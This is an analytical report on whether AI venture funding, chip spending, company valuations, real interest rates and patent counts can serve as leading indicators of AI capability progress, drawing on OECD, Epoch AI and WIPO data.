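These fits are weaker evidence than they look, because a smooth upward curve will fit almost any series that grows for decades, and each series has only 9 to 26 observations. The benchmark measures also grew much faster than papers over the long run, doubling about every 2.5 to 3 years. Douglas and Verstyuk suspect their computing series is partly responsible. It covers all computers and assumes AI's share of them stayed constant, although Nvidia's revenue rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022. The value of α comes from 2017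 data alone, for an industry much broader than AI.

The model pairs each year's inputs with the same year's output, so it can't show which moves first. Nearly all the growth in its computing series came from falling prices, with only modest growth in investment. In frontier training now, spending is growing much faster than performance per dollar, so the study is weak evidence about how a surge of money affects capability. It is better evidence that researchers matter, and their salaries appear in funding totals but not in chip sales.

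### The fall in funding from 2021 to 2023

Total AI venture capital fell between 2021 and 2023 while AI capability rose. In the OECD's data, funding dropped by 52%, from $257.3 billion to $123.6 billion, over the same period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Funding then recovered to $258.7 billion in 2025.

CB Insights' figures show a 43% fall over the same two years, so the decline does not result only from how the OECD classifies companies. The table compares both series with two narrower ones, in billions of dollars. A dash marks a year without a comparable figure.

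| Year | AI venture capital (OECD) | AI funding (CB Insights) | Generative AI (OECD) | AI chip spending (Epoch AI, in 2025 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 257.3 | 114.9 | – | – |
| 2022 | – | – | 2.8 | – |
| 2023 | 123.6 | 65.6 | 15.3 | 38.9 |
| 2024 | – | 114.4 | – | 120.3 |
| 2025 | 258.7 | 225.8 | 35.3 | 196.0 |

The fall had little to do with AI. Venture capital of all kinds peaked at more than $800 billion in 2021, when the pandemic drew investors to remote work and telemedicine, and then dropped. Investment in AI for healthcare, drugs and biotechnology, for example, more than tripled to $25 billion between 2019 and 2021 and had halved by 2023. AI's share of all venture capital was about 32% in 2021 and 30% in 2022, so AI companies lost funding at about the same rate as other companies.

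Total venture capital fails as a leading indicator of AI capability, with or without a delay between funding and results. The 2021 peak came one or two years before ChatGPT and GPT-4, about as long as it takes to turn money into a model. But with the same delay, the low funding of 2023 would have predicted slow progress in 2024 and 2025, when the ECI in fact rose faster than before.

Generative AI funding followed capability much more clearly. It rose more than fivefold in the year after ChatGPT's release, from $2.8 billion to $15.3 billion, while AI venture capital as a whole was at its low point. The size of the jump is uncertain because the OECD's generative AI category seems to omit some of the largest developers. Chip purchases rose at the same time, from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $15.5 billion in the fourth.

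### Which causes which

In the AI investment boom, most of the money came after the advance in capability. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) attributes the boom to ChatGPT and the language models that followed, which quickly gained hundreds of millions of users and billions of dollars in revenue. John Dinsdale of Synergy Research Group, quoted by CIO Dive, also dates the strongest growth in cloud companies' spending and capacity to the period since ChatGPT's launch.

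The money then paid for more capable models, which attracted more money. Anthropic is an example of how fast this cycle can be. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, largely because customers wanted its models for coding and for work as agents. Its spending on computing power reportedly doubled from about $3 billion in that quarter to $6 billion in the second, then reached nearly $10 billion in the third. It uses that computing power both to serve existing customers and to train its next models.

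Annual data can't show whether investment raises AI capability or follows it when the full cycle, from investment to capability and back to investment, takes about a year. A Granger test, which checks whether past investment improves forecasts of capability, wouldn't settle the question either, because investors may simply have anticipated the progress. Forecasters could still use such a signal, but the OECD series has only one large fall and one recovery in the relevant period, which is far too little for a reliable test.

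### Why frontier developers' spending is a better candidate

Frontier developers' spending on computing power is more likely than venture capital to move before AI capability, because developers need that power to build the next model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. That is a 17-fold increase in two years, while OECD venture capital for AI roughly doubled.

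Total chip sales are a loose proxy for what frontier developers can train. The five frontier developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest went to uses such as choosing which posts appear in an Instagram feed. If the frontier developers keep growing faster than the industry, their share will rise, and total chip sales will become a better guide to what they can train.

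Frontier developers' computing power is still an imperfect measure of what goes into new models. OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to serve customers, a larger share than in 2024, so its research capacity grew more slowly than the total. The compute used in a final training run can also be misleading. According to an analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on the later stages of training, with a smaller model. Good data are also scarce. OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has disclosed its capacity over several years, and Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100s.

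A steady rise in spending adds little to a capability forecast, because the capability trend already reflects it. Forecasters learn something new only when spending departs from its trend, and such departures can be small. Epoch AI had projected that the big cloud companies' capital expenditure would be $155.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Bogaart and colleagues put the actual figure at $156.1 billion.

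Even a large change in spending growth would be hard to see in capability data. If growth in training costs halved, from 3.5-fold to 1.75-fold a year, the logarithm of effective compute would grow 18% more slowly with algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year, or 25% more slowly with it growing threefold. At the ECI's recent pace of 14 points a year, progress would slow by 2.5 to 3.5 points a year, which is small compared with the 18-point uncertainty range for GPT-4's score.

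### DeepSeek and cheaper methods

In January 2025, within months of OpenAI's release of o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed nearly as well as o1 and seems to have needed less computing power to train. A forecaster who had estimated each company's capability from its spending would have greatly underestimated DeepSeek.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* presents DeepSeek's methods as an example of an existing pattern, in which new techniques and better data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year. Combined with better chips, that rate would cut the cost of matching a $100 million model to about $22 million after one year, and a tenfold rate would cut it to about $7 million. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of running a model at a given level of benchmark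 performance also falls, by five- to tenfold a year.

The capability that a given investment buys changes over time. In the simple formula C = a + k·log(I), where C is capability and I is investment, cheaper methods raise a every year. They raise it unevenly, because a company can adopt a rival's technique long before it could match the rival's budget. An estimate of a from 2023 data would have been out of date by 2025.

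Cheaper methods did not reduce total investment either. Chip spending rose by 63% in the year of R1's release. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that a year later the cost of computing was falling, but use was growing faster, so total spending kept rising. Strong demand also pushed up the price of renting AI chips by about 30% in 2026, so part of the extra spending by developers that rent went to higher prices rather than more computing power.

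## Can valuations and investment booms be read as forecasts of AI progress?

Share prices are available immediately, need no revision and depend on what investors expect, so they could in principle move before AI capability does. But investors who buy shares in an AI company are betting on its profits, and turning that bet into a forecast of AI progress requires several more assumptions.

### From a valuation to a forecast

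Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. The shares closed their first day of trading at $97, which valued the company at $1.3 trillion (Bhuiyan, *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, 2026). *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (Inquisitr, 2026) gives a higher valuation despite using the lower offer price. Its figure is fully diluted, meaning that it includes shares the company may have to issue later, for example to employees.

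Suppose investors want a return of 10% a year, which is their discount rate. A company worth $1.3 trillion today must then be worth about $3.4 trillion in ten years, ignoring dividends and new shares. If investors in 2036 pay 20 times a year's profit for the company, it must earn about $168 billion a year by then. In symbols,

V = M × s × m × 20 ÷ 1.1¹⁰

where V is today's valuation, M is the size of the AI market in 2036, s is the company's share of it and m is its profit margin. Very different futures give the same V.

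| | Fast progress, thin margins | Slow progress, fat margins |
|---|---|---|
| AI market in 2036 | $5.6 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
| Anthropic's market share | 30% | 30% |
| Anthropic's revenue | $1.68 trillion | $420 billion |
| Profit margin | 10% | 40% |
| Profit | $168 billion | $168 billion |
| Revenue growth needed from 2026 | 38% a year | 20% a year |
| Valuation today | $1.3 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

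AI could progress quickly and do a large part of the economy's work, while rivals sell models that are nearly as good and customers keep most of the benefit. It could also progress slowly and remain a tool for programmers and offices, with the few companies able to build it charging high prices. There is already some pressure on prices. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

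Valuations also depend on the discount rate. If investors required a return of 12% a year instead of 10%, the same expected profit would be worth about a sixth less today, even if their expectations about AI had not changed.

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) give further reasons to distrust share prices as forecasts of AI progress. A government might seize the profits of a company that built transformative AI, and AI that killed everyone would make all shares worthless. They also worried that the leading developers might not be publicly traded, which is less of a problem now that Anthropic is.

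### The interest-rate argument

Chow and colleagues would rather watch real interest rates, which are interest rates after subtracting expected inflation. Their argument has four premises:

1. Transformative AI would either make people much richer, with the world economy growing by more than 30% a year, or cause human extinction.
2. Either prospect weakens the reason to save. An extra dollar is worth less to somebody who expects to be rich, and nothing to somebody who expects to be dead.
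3. When people save less and borrow more, real interest rates rise.
4. Bond investors look far ahead, so long-term real rates would rise years before the AI arrived.

If all four hold, low long-term rates mean investors don't expect transformative AI soon. In an earlier post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded from the low rates at the time that either transformative AI was decades away or the market was badly wrong.

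The simplest version of the theory is the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption and σ is their willingness to shift spending between years. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A higher risk of extinction raises ρ, because people have less reason to wait.

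The example assumes that everyone is certain of the growth. If people are uncertain, the same theory implies a much weaker signal. Suppose AI has a probability p of transforming or ending the world before a bond pays out in T years. In the most extreme case, a dollar would then be worth nothing to its owner. It would keep its normal value otherwise, so the bond should still sell for at least 1 − p of its normal price, and its yearly yield can rise by at most −ln(1 − p)/T. For a 30-year bond, a 10% chance of transformation adds at most 0.35 percentage points, and a 50% chance at most 2.3. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors are not confident of transformative AI, but are consistent with investors giving it a one-in-ten chance.

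Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates with forecasts from professional economists in up to 89 countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. But changes in expected growth explained at most 10% of the changes in rates, so many other factors move rates more than a 10% chance of transformative AI would.

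Most replies dispute the second premise. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on an economics blog, objects that "economic growth" covers more than one thing. Chow and colleagues themselves accept two exceptions. If AI brings a stream of new goods, such as treatments that add decades of healthy life, even very rich people will want more money. And if people care only about being richer than their neighbours, growth that makes everyone richer gives them no reason to save less. Both exceptions apply only to the good outcome, so the prospect of extinction would still raise interest rates.

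Another reply is that people who fear AI will take their jobs may save more, and if they want safe assets, they push down government bond yields. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which economic growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the risk-free rate falls to near zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. In an earlier model by Maresca (2025), households compete to own more of the future economy, and their expectations alone could push rates up well before any breakthrough. Because expectations of AI progress can move rates in either direction in these models, a change in rates is hard to read as a forecast.

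Interest rates have risen since *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Chow and colleagues, 2023) cited a 30-year US real rate of 1.6% in May 2023 as evidence against the arrival of transformative AGI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found that by November 2026 government bond yields had reached near two-decade highs in several advanced economies. These yields include expected inflation, and the Bank links the rise mainly to energy prices, resilient growth and, in some countries, fiscal and political uncertainty. It adds that AI investment may be pushing up real rates by increasing the demand for capital. This mechanism differs from the one in the argument because it depends on companies borrowing to build data centres now, whether or not anybody expects 30% growth.

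### Innovation in hot markets

Investment booms have a reputation for funding bad companies. *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) tested this by following 12,285 American start-ups that received their first venture capital between 1985 and 2004 until the end of 2010. It measured how active the market was when each start-up was funded by counting the other start-ups that got their first funding in the same quarter.

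Start-ups funded in a busy quarter (the 75th percentile) had a 35% chance of failure, compared with 20% for those funded in a quiet one (the 25th). But those from busy quarters that went public were worth about $54 million more on the day they listed, after controlling for industry and listing year. They also filed more patents in their first three years after funding, an average of 6.5 compared with 5.4, and other inventors cited each patent more often.

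To test whether money changes which ideas get funded or good ideas attract money, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used the amount raised five to eight quarters earlier by buyout funds, which take over established companies. Pension funds and universities tend to invest in buyouts and venture capital together, so a good year for buyout funds brings more money to start-ups for reasons unrelated to their ideas. The effects were larger with this method. The same experienced investors also made riskier choices in hot markets than in cold ones, so newcomers with poor judgement don't explain the whole pattern.

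Their averages also give a rough estimate of the innovation from hot and cold quarters. Investors funded 213 start-ups in a hot quarter, of which 10% went public, and 95 in a cold one, of which 13% did. Multiplying the number that went public by the patents per company gives about 138 patents for a hot quarter and 67 for a cold one. The number of patents per start-up funded is nearly equal, so hot quarters produced more innovation mostly because investors funded more companies.

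The study covers small first investments, whereas most of today's AI money goes to a few frontier developers and their data centres. It is therefore better evidence that booms widen the range of ideas people try than that they speed up improvements in the best models. It also shows why a wave of failed AI start-ups wouldn't mean that the technology had stalled.

### The telecoms boom

In the late 1990s, investors put large sums into telecoms companies, which laid far more optical fibre than their customers needed. Share prices collapsed from 2000, and Global Crossing and WorldCom, two of the largest network owners, went bankrupt in 2002. But engineers kept finding ways to send more data down each fibre, and internet traffic kept growing. New owners bought the networks cheaply and later used them for broadband and online video. Anyone who treated telecoms shares as a forecast of network technology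 would have expected too much progress in 1999 and far too little in 2002.

An AI crash would leave behind assets less durable than fibre. Fibre lasts for decades, but at the recent rate of improvement, new chips offer about five times as much performance per dollar as those sold four years earlier. Cheap second-hand computing power would help surviving developers for a few years at most.

### How finance could slow AI progress

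A crash would affect capability mainly by cutting funding for computing power. Three features of the current boom make a sudden cut more likely.

Suppliers fund some of their own customers. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer that spends it on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales, though no outside customer has paid for anything. Higher sales can raise its share price and help it fund the next deal, while lower sales can have the opposite effect. The telecoms equipment makers Lucent and Nortel lent money to their customers in the 1990s and lost much of it when the customers failed. The Bank of England warned in November that AI financing is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", so financial trouble at one company is more likely to spread to others.

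According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England expects big cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is more than double the previous year's total and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. A company that funds data centres from its profits can wait out a bad year, but one that borrows must keep paying interest and may have to refinance when lenders are nervous.

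Developers have also promised to spend money that they haven't yet earned. Anthropic's stock-market filing lists $895.4 billion in commitments, mostly for computing power and infrastructure. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that about $448 billion of that falls before the end of 2030, while customers mostly pay for what they use and much of the revenue has no long-term contract. The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments, according to *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (EconoTimes, 2026).

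These commitments average about $105 billion a year until 2030, compared with revenue of $68 billion a year at the latest quarterly rate. If revenue grew by 20% a year, as in the slow-progress example, Anthropic would take in about $455 billion by the end of 2030, and the commitments would use almost all of it. If revenue grew by 38% a year, it would take in about $666 billion, and the commitments would use two-thirds. Anthropic could therefore justify its valuation with slow progress and high margins in 2036, but it would struggle to pay its bills before then without raising more money or renegotiating the commitments.

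### A sound boom or a bubble?

People who think the boom is sound can point to paying customers. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, but Nolan notes that this included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, and that the company attributed the loss mainly to expensive short-term computing contracts. A company that pays extra for computing power at short notice has too little capacity, whereas the telecoms companies had too much. Its long-term contracts should be cheaper. The cloud companies also have large profits, which the Bank of England, in its *Financial Stability Report* (2025), expected to pay for about half of the AI infrastructure built over five years.

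People who think the AI boom is a bubble accept that the revenue is real but doubt it can grow fast enough. Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and competition is already lowering prices. In December 2025 the Bank of England said US share valuations were close to their most stretched since the dot-com bubble. In July 2026 it still saw "uncertainty over the scale and timing of future productivity gains", as Taaffe-Maguire (2026) reported in *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence*. Even Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has predicted "overbuild", in an interview quoted in *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI*.

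The two sides disagree mainly about profits, and AI could improve quickly whichever is right. If the boom is sound, spending keeps growing and the capability trend continues.

If the boom is a bubble, training budgets might stop growing. If spending accounts for 32% to 46% of the growth in effective compute, as estimated earlier, the ECI's average gain of 14 points a year would fall to between 7.5 and 9.5 points. On that estimate, progress would continue at more than half its former pace even if investors lost most of their money. The slowdown could be worse, because developers also need computing power to discover better algorithms.

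The slowdown would also take time to appear. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before its share sale raised another $81.3 billion. Even with no revenue, the September sum would cover its average commitments for more than a year. A crash in AI shares would therefore be a poor guide to the next few models, though a long freeze in lending would be a good reason to lower forecasts for later years.

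## What do AI patent counts measure, and how late do they arrive?

AI patent counts measure how many inventions people have tried to protect with patent filings that appear to involve AI. Most inventions enter the public record about 18 months after the first filing, but the record can trail research by much longer. When generative AI moved from an older image-making method to language models, patents took about four years to reflect the change.

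### From an invention to a data point

Suppose the Toronto company from the earlier example gets its cheaper training method to work in October 2023 and applies for a Canadian patent. The patent office normally keeps the application secret for 18 months. During the first 12 months, the company can apply in other countries and keep its original filing date. An examiner separately decides whether the method is new and inventive enough for a patent. This examination can take years and may end in refusal.

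| Step | Date | Where the invention is counted |
|---|---|---|
| First application, in Canada | October 2023 | Filing-year count for 2023 |
| Applications in the US and Europe | By October 2024 | No new invention, but two more applications |
| First publication | April 2025 | Publication-year count for 2025 |
| US patent granted | 2026 | Grant count for 2026 |

If three applications cover one method, a count of applications would record it as three inventions. Analysts therefore usually count patent families, each of which groups all the documents, in any country, that cover one invention.

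The filing date is the closest to the invention itself. RISIS (2019), a European research-data project, treats the first filing and the first publication as the dates that matter for tracking new knowledge. But filing-year counts are always incomplete for the most recent months. A chart drawn in December 2026 would miss most applications filed since June 2025, so its line would drop steeply even if filings were rising fast.

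Publication-year counts avoid that false drop, but they date each invention a year or two late. In its July 2024 press release, WIPO described 54,000 generative AI inventions as "filed" between 2014 and 2023, although it had counted them by year of first publication. The count therefore missed many inventions filed in 2022 and 2023 that had not yet been published.

Grants come later still, and they depend on how quickly and strictly examiners work. Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), counts 131,121 AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, the latest year available, up 8.2% from 2023. WIPO's count of published AI patent families, granted or not, rose from almost 230,000 in 2023 to more than 435,000 in 2025, or about 38% a year. The two counts also use different definitions of AI and cover different years. A quoted figure for "growth in AI patents" could refer to either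 type of count unless the writer says which.

### WIPO's generative AI series

The best-known series comes from WIPO's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which covers 2014 to 2023, and *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026), which extends it to 2025. Patent offices had no category for generative AI, so WIPO built its own. Analysts first gathered a broad set of candidates with keyword searches, existing patent categories and about a hundred prompts to an AI search tool. They then trained a classifier, based on Google's language model BERT, to pick out the patent families that concerned generative AI.

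In a sample test, 80% of the patent families the classifier accepted belonged in the category (a precision of 0.8), and it found 90% of the families that belonged there (a recall of 0.9). If those rates applied to the full 2025 count of 37,808, the true number would be about 33,600 (37,808 × 0.8 ÷ 0.9). An error of that size has little effect on measured growth if it stays the same every year.

The series starts at 733 families in 2014. The table shows its last three years and, for each, when applicants would have filed if every office took exactly 18 months to publish.

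| Year of publication | Generative AI families | Growth | Approximate filing period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 14,080 | – | July 2021 to June 2022 |
| 2024 | 18,862 | 34% | July 2022 to June 2023 |
| 2025 | 37,808 | 100% | July 2023 to June 2024 |

The filing periods are approximate, partly because China, where most of these families originate, often publishes sooner, but they still explain the odd pattern of growth. Most of the 2023 families were filed before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and the 2025 figure is the first to cover a full year of filings after the release.

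The series is a misleading guide to invention in generative AI during 2024 and 2025. Growth in 2024 was below the average of about 45% a year that WIPO had found since 2017, which looks like a slowdown in invention, but the Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise faster that year. The doubling in 2025 mostly reflects work from 2023 and early 2024.

Filings by the Japanese technology group SoftBank add to the distortion. SoftBank holds 2,985 generative AI patent families, and WIPO reports that the company filed almost all of them in 2023 and that they were published in 2025. Without them, growth in 2025 would have been about 85%. A chart by filing year would show the same burst in 2023.

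The 2024 report correctly predicted that patents would accelerate in 2024 and 2025. That barely tested patents as a leading indicator, because WIPO based the prediction on faster data. New generative AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, surged around ChatGPT's release. Scientific papers surged in 2023, which accounted for more than 45% of the generative AI papers in WIPO's ten-year sample. WIPO expected patents to follow after the 18-month delay.

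The 2026 update also shows that generative AI's share of all AI patent families rose from 6.1% in 2023 to 8.7% in 2025, and that language models replaced adversarial networks as the model type with the most families. It counts about 56,700 generative AI families for 2024 and 2025 combined, more than the 54,358 from the previous ten years. The update left the earlier figures almost unchanged. Both reports, for example, give 881 language-model families for 2023. Patent counts arrive late, but because publication dates do not change, the counts stay fairly stable as long as the definition does, unlike funding totals.

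### How the definition changes the total

The number of AI patents can differ almost ninefold between reasonable definitions. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2022) compared four methods of identifying AI patents among US patents granted between 1990 and 2019.

| Method | What makes a patent an AI patent | Patents found | Average yearly growth | Recent growth |
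|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | The text contains a term such as "neural network" | 67,187 | 16% | Speeding up |
| Science citations | It cites at least one AI research paper | 178,004 | 15% | Slowing down |
| WIPO (2019 method) | It matches a list of patent categories, keywords or both | 158,652 | 14% | Speeding up |
| US patent office | A machine-learning classifier labels it as AI | 595,047 | 13% | Slowing down |

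The methods differ in which patents they count, as well as how many. Only 10,859 patents appear in all four counts, less than 1.5% of those that appear in at least one. No two counts overlapped by much more than 20% in any year.

For measuring pace, the last column is the most troubling. A forecaster can tolerate uncertainty about the level if the trend is clear. The four methods give similar average growth rates, but they split evenly on whether AI invention was speeding up or slowing down by 2019. Hötte and colleagues sensibly recommend using several methods rather than choosing one, but here a forecaster who uses all four learns only that the trend is unclear.

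The split is partly due to some methods defining AI more broadly than others. The US patent office counts eight technologies as AI, including speech recognition, planning systems and specialised hardware. Neural network patents therefore make up a smaller share of its count than of a count based on terms like "deep learning", so a boom in them raises its total by a smaller percentage. Keyword searches can also miss a new approach until someone adds its name to the list.

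Even a single patent office can change what it counts as AI. *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update* (Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues, 2025) describes how the US office replaced its classifier with one that uses a newer language model and was trained on more borderline cases. The old and new versions disagreed on 70% of the documents that at least one of them classified as machine learning.

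The office's reviewers then checked 229 disputed documents by hand. The new classifier had a precision of 68% and a recall of 79% on these documents, compared with 50% and 21% for the old one. These scores understate the accuracy of both versions because they cover only hard cases. The new classifier also finds many more AI patents in each year, so a researcher who joined the old series to the new one would see an apparent jump in AI invention caused entirely by the change of classifier.

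The classifier gives each document a score between 0 and 1, and users choose the cut-off above which it counts as AI. Pairolero and colleagues show that a higher cut-off lowers the new total to roughly the old one. The number of AI patents therefore depends partly on the cut-off, and a trend is meaningful only if the cut-off stays fixed.

### From adversarial networks to language models

A change of method within AI gives a better measure of the delay in patent counts than total counts do, because we know roughly when the change happened. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained against each other, one to produce images and the other to tell them apart from real ones. GANs dominated image generation in the late 2010s. Large language models (LLMs), which learn to predict text, then became the centre of generative AI.

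| Families published | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GANs | 2,370 | about 3,900 | 5,245 |
| LLMs | 881 | about 5,500 | about 14,100 |

The 2024 figures, which come from subtracting the other years from WIPO's totals, show LLM patent families overtaking GAN families that year. If the ratio of LLM to GAN families rose smoothly between the middle of 2023 and the middle of 2024, the two counts were equal in about March 2024.

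The length of the delay depends on the starting point. In May 2020, OpenAI described GPT-3, which showed how much language models gain from scale. ChatGPT followed in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023.

| Starting point | Years until LLM families overtook GAN families | Years until WIPO reported it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| ChatGPT | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| GPT-4 | 1.0 | 3.3 |

GPT-3 is the best starting point for measuring how far patents lag behind the research frontier, because by then researchers could see what large language models could do. The patent chart was about four years behind GPT-3. Roughly a year and a half of that was the wait for applications to be published, and the rest was the time most applicants took to turn to language models. The shorter delay after ChatGPT is a better measure of how quickly companies responded to a successful product.

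The last column includes the time WIPO took to update its report, which it released on 14 July 2026. Anyone with access to a patent database could have found the changeover sooner. But a government official relying on WIPO's published figures would have seen GANs in the lead until the update, more than three years after GPT-4 was released.

The rise of LLMs was visible in patent growth rates earlier than in totals. LLM patent families rose from 53 in 2020 to 881 in 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year, while GAN families grew only moderately. WIPO pointed this out in 2024, when GANs still had many more families. Forecasters who use patents to spot new methods should therefore look for small, fast-growing categories.

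The changeover may have come later than March 2024, because WIPO's published search for LLMs covers the full description of each invention, while its search for GANs covers only the title, abstract and claims (the part that defines what the patent protects). An application for a customer-service tool could therefore count as an LLM patent because its description mentions a language model in passing, but a similar mention of a GAN in the description would not make it a GAN patent.

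Changes in vocabulary also inflate the growth of LLM patents. WIPO's five model categories added up to 31% of all generative AI patent families in 2023 and 69% in 2025, although some families fall into more than one category. Applicants have become much more likely to name the type of model they use, and "large language model" is the fashionable name. Counts based on these names can greatly misstate how many patents use a method. LLMs are by definition autoregressive, meaning they produce each word from the words before it, yet WIPO found only 557 autoregressive families in 2025, compared with about 14,100 for LLMs.

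These problems make the size of the LLM lead uncertain, but LLMs probably do lead. Even if all of SoftBank's patent families concerned LLMs, removing them would leave about 11,100 LLM families in 2025, still twice the GAN figure.

Image generation is a fairer comparison, because GANs and their main successor, diffusion models, do the same job and WIPO searched the same parts of the documents for both. A diffusion model starts with random noise and gradually turns it into a picture. Stable Diffusion, a widely used one, came out in August 2022. Patent families for diffusion models rose from 18 in 2020 to 441 in 2023 and nearly 4,000 in 2025. GANs still had more in 2025, with 5,245, three years after diffusion models had taken over in practice.

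GAN patent families also more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, although WIPO says GANs are no longer at the technological forefront. Some of these patents may be useful, since companies still use GANs to sharpen images and create artificial training data. But a total that counts each one the same as a patent on a new way to train frontier models is a poor measure of progress at the frontier.

### When the delay matters

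A fixed delay does not distort a steady growth rate. If F(t) is the number of inventions filed per year at time t, the number published is roughly

P(t) = F(t − 1.5)

If filings double every year, publications, which follow 18 months later, also double every year. A chart of publications would therefore show the correct growth rate but understate current filings, which would be 2^1.5, or about 2.8, times as high as current publications.

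The delay is a problem when the growth rate changes, which is what someone tracking the pace of progress most wants to know. If filings began to triple every year, the published count would keep doubling for another 18 months. A forecaster could try to shorten the wait with a nowcast, an estimate of the current value of something whose official measure arrives late. WIPO suggests looking at patent offices that publish early, such as China's. That would show Chinese filings sooner, but those may not rise and fall with the work of American frontier developers.

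The newest WIPO figures mostly cover applications filed between July 2023 and June 2024, before OpenAI released its reasoning model o1-preview. So in December 2026, the leading global series on generative AI patents still includes few inventions made in response to reasoning models, and it cannot show whether invention has sped up since those models appeared.

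## Why do patent rankings differ so much from who leads in AI?

At the end of 2025, SoftBank owned 2,985 generative AI patent families, more than any other company, while OpenAI had 35 patent filings. In WIPO's ranking of the 25 largest owners, Ping An, a Chinese insurance group, is third. State Grid, which runs most of China's electricity network, is sixth, one place above Alphabet. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek are not in the ranking.

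The economist Zvi Griliches gave the general reasons for such mismatches in *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators* (1990). The law doesn't allow patents on some inventions, companies choose not to patent others, and patents differ enormously in value. Griliches also found that research spending explained about 90% of the differences in patenting between firms, but only about 30% of the changes over time within a firm. A patent count can therefore show that Samsung does more research than a start-up, but may not reveal a sudden advance at either.

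### Why frontier developers keep secrets

If the Toronto company from the earlier example patented its cheaper training method, the patent office would publish the details after 18 months. Rivals could then use the method freely in any country where the company had no patent. They might also use it undetected where the company did have one, because training happens inside a data centre and the finished model may show no trace of the method. Secrecy would be cheaper and probably safer. A patent would be worth more if the company invented a new way to edit documents with AI, because every user could see it and a rival could copy it within weeks.

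OpenAI's filings fit this pattern. WIPO describes them as covering product features such as image generation, code generation and text editing, rather than the basic design of OpenAI's models. It infers that the company relies mainly on trade secrets and on moving faster than its rivals. If so, the 35 filings contain little of the work that made each GPT model better than the last.

Manufacturers preferred secrecy to patents long before modern AI. In 1994, Cohen, Nelson and Walsh surveyed 1,478 American industrial research laboratories for *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000). On average, the laboratories judged secrecy effective for about half of their new products, and patents for about a third. For new production processes, secrecy remained at about half, but patents fell to less than a quarter. A method of training AI resembles a production process, since customers buy access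 to the model and never see how the developer made it.

Some advances are neither secret nor patented. DeepSeek described how it trained R1 in a public paper and let anyone download the model, which gave other developers much useful knowledge without adding to patent counts. Google patented the transformer in 2019, but rivals still built their language models on it.

### Why other companies file so many

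Companies often file patents for reasons other than preventing copying. In the 1994 survey, 82% of the laboratories that had patented new products said they wanted to block rivals from patenting something related, and 59% said they wanted to avoid lawsuits. A company with thousands of patents can respond to a lawsuit by countersuing, which gives both sides a reason to settle. This protection is most valuable to large, established companies, whose many products expose them to lawsuits.

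Patent law also affects what companies file. In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the US Supreme Court ruled that running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer doesn't make it patentable. AI methods are largely mathematical, so patent examiners often raise this objection. In *Recentive v. Fox* (2025), an appeals court rejected patents on applying standard machine learning to television scheduling. Later that year, the US patent office overturned its own rejection of a Google DeepMind application for a way to train a model on new tasks without losing old skills, and made the decision a precedent. Rulings like these can raise or lower the number of filings even if the amount of invention stays the same.

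A company doesn't need its own model to file generative AI patents. A Japanese article for patent drafters, *生成AIビジネスを保護するための特許明細書の作成および中間処理対応に関する考察* (2026), suggests patenting the connection between a company's own system and a language model, the way the system writes prompts, and what it does with the model's answers. It also discusses how to respond when examiners object that a method of writing prompts doesn't legally count as an invention.

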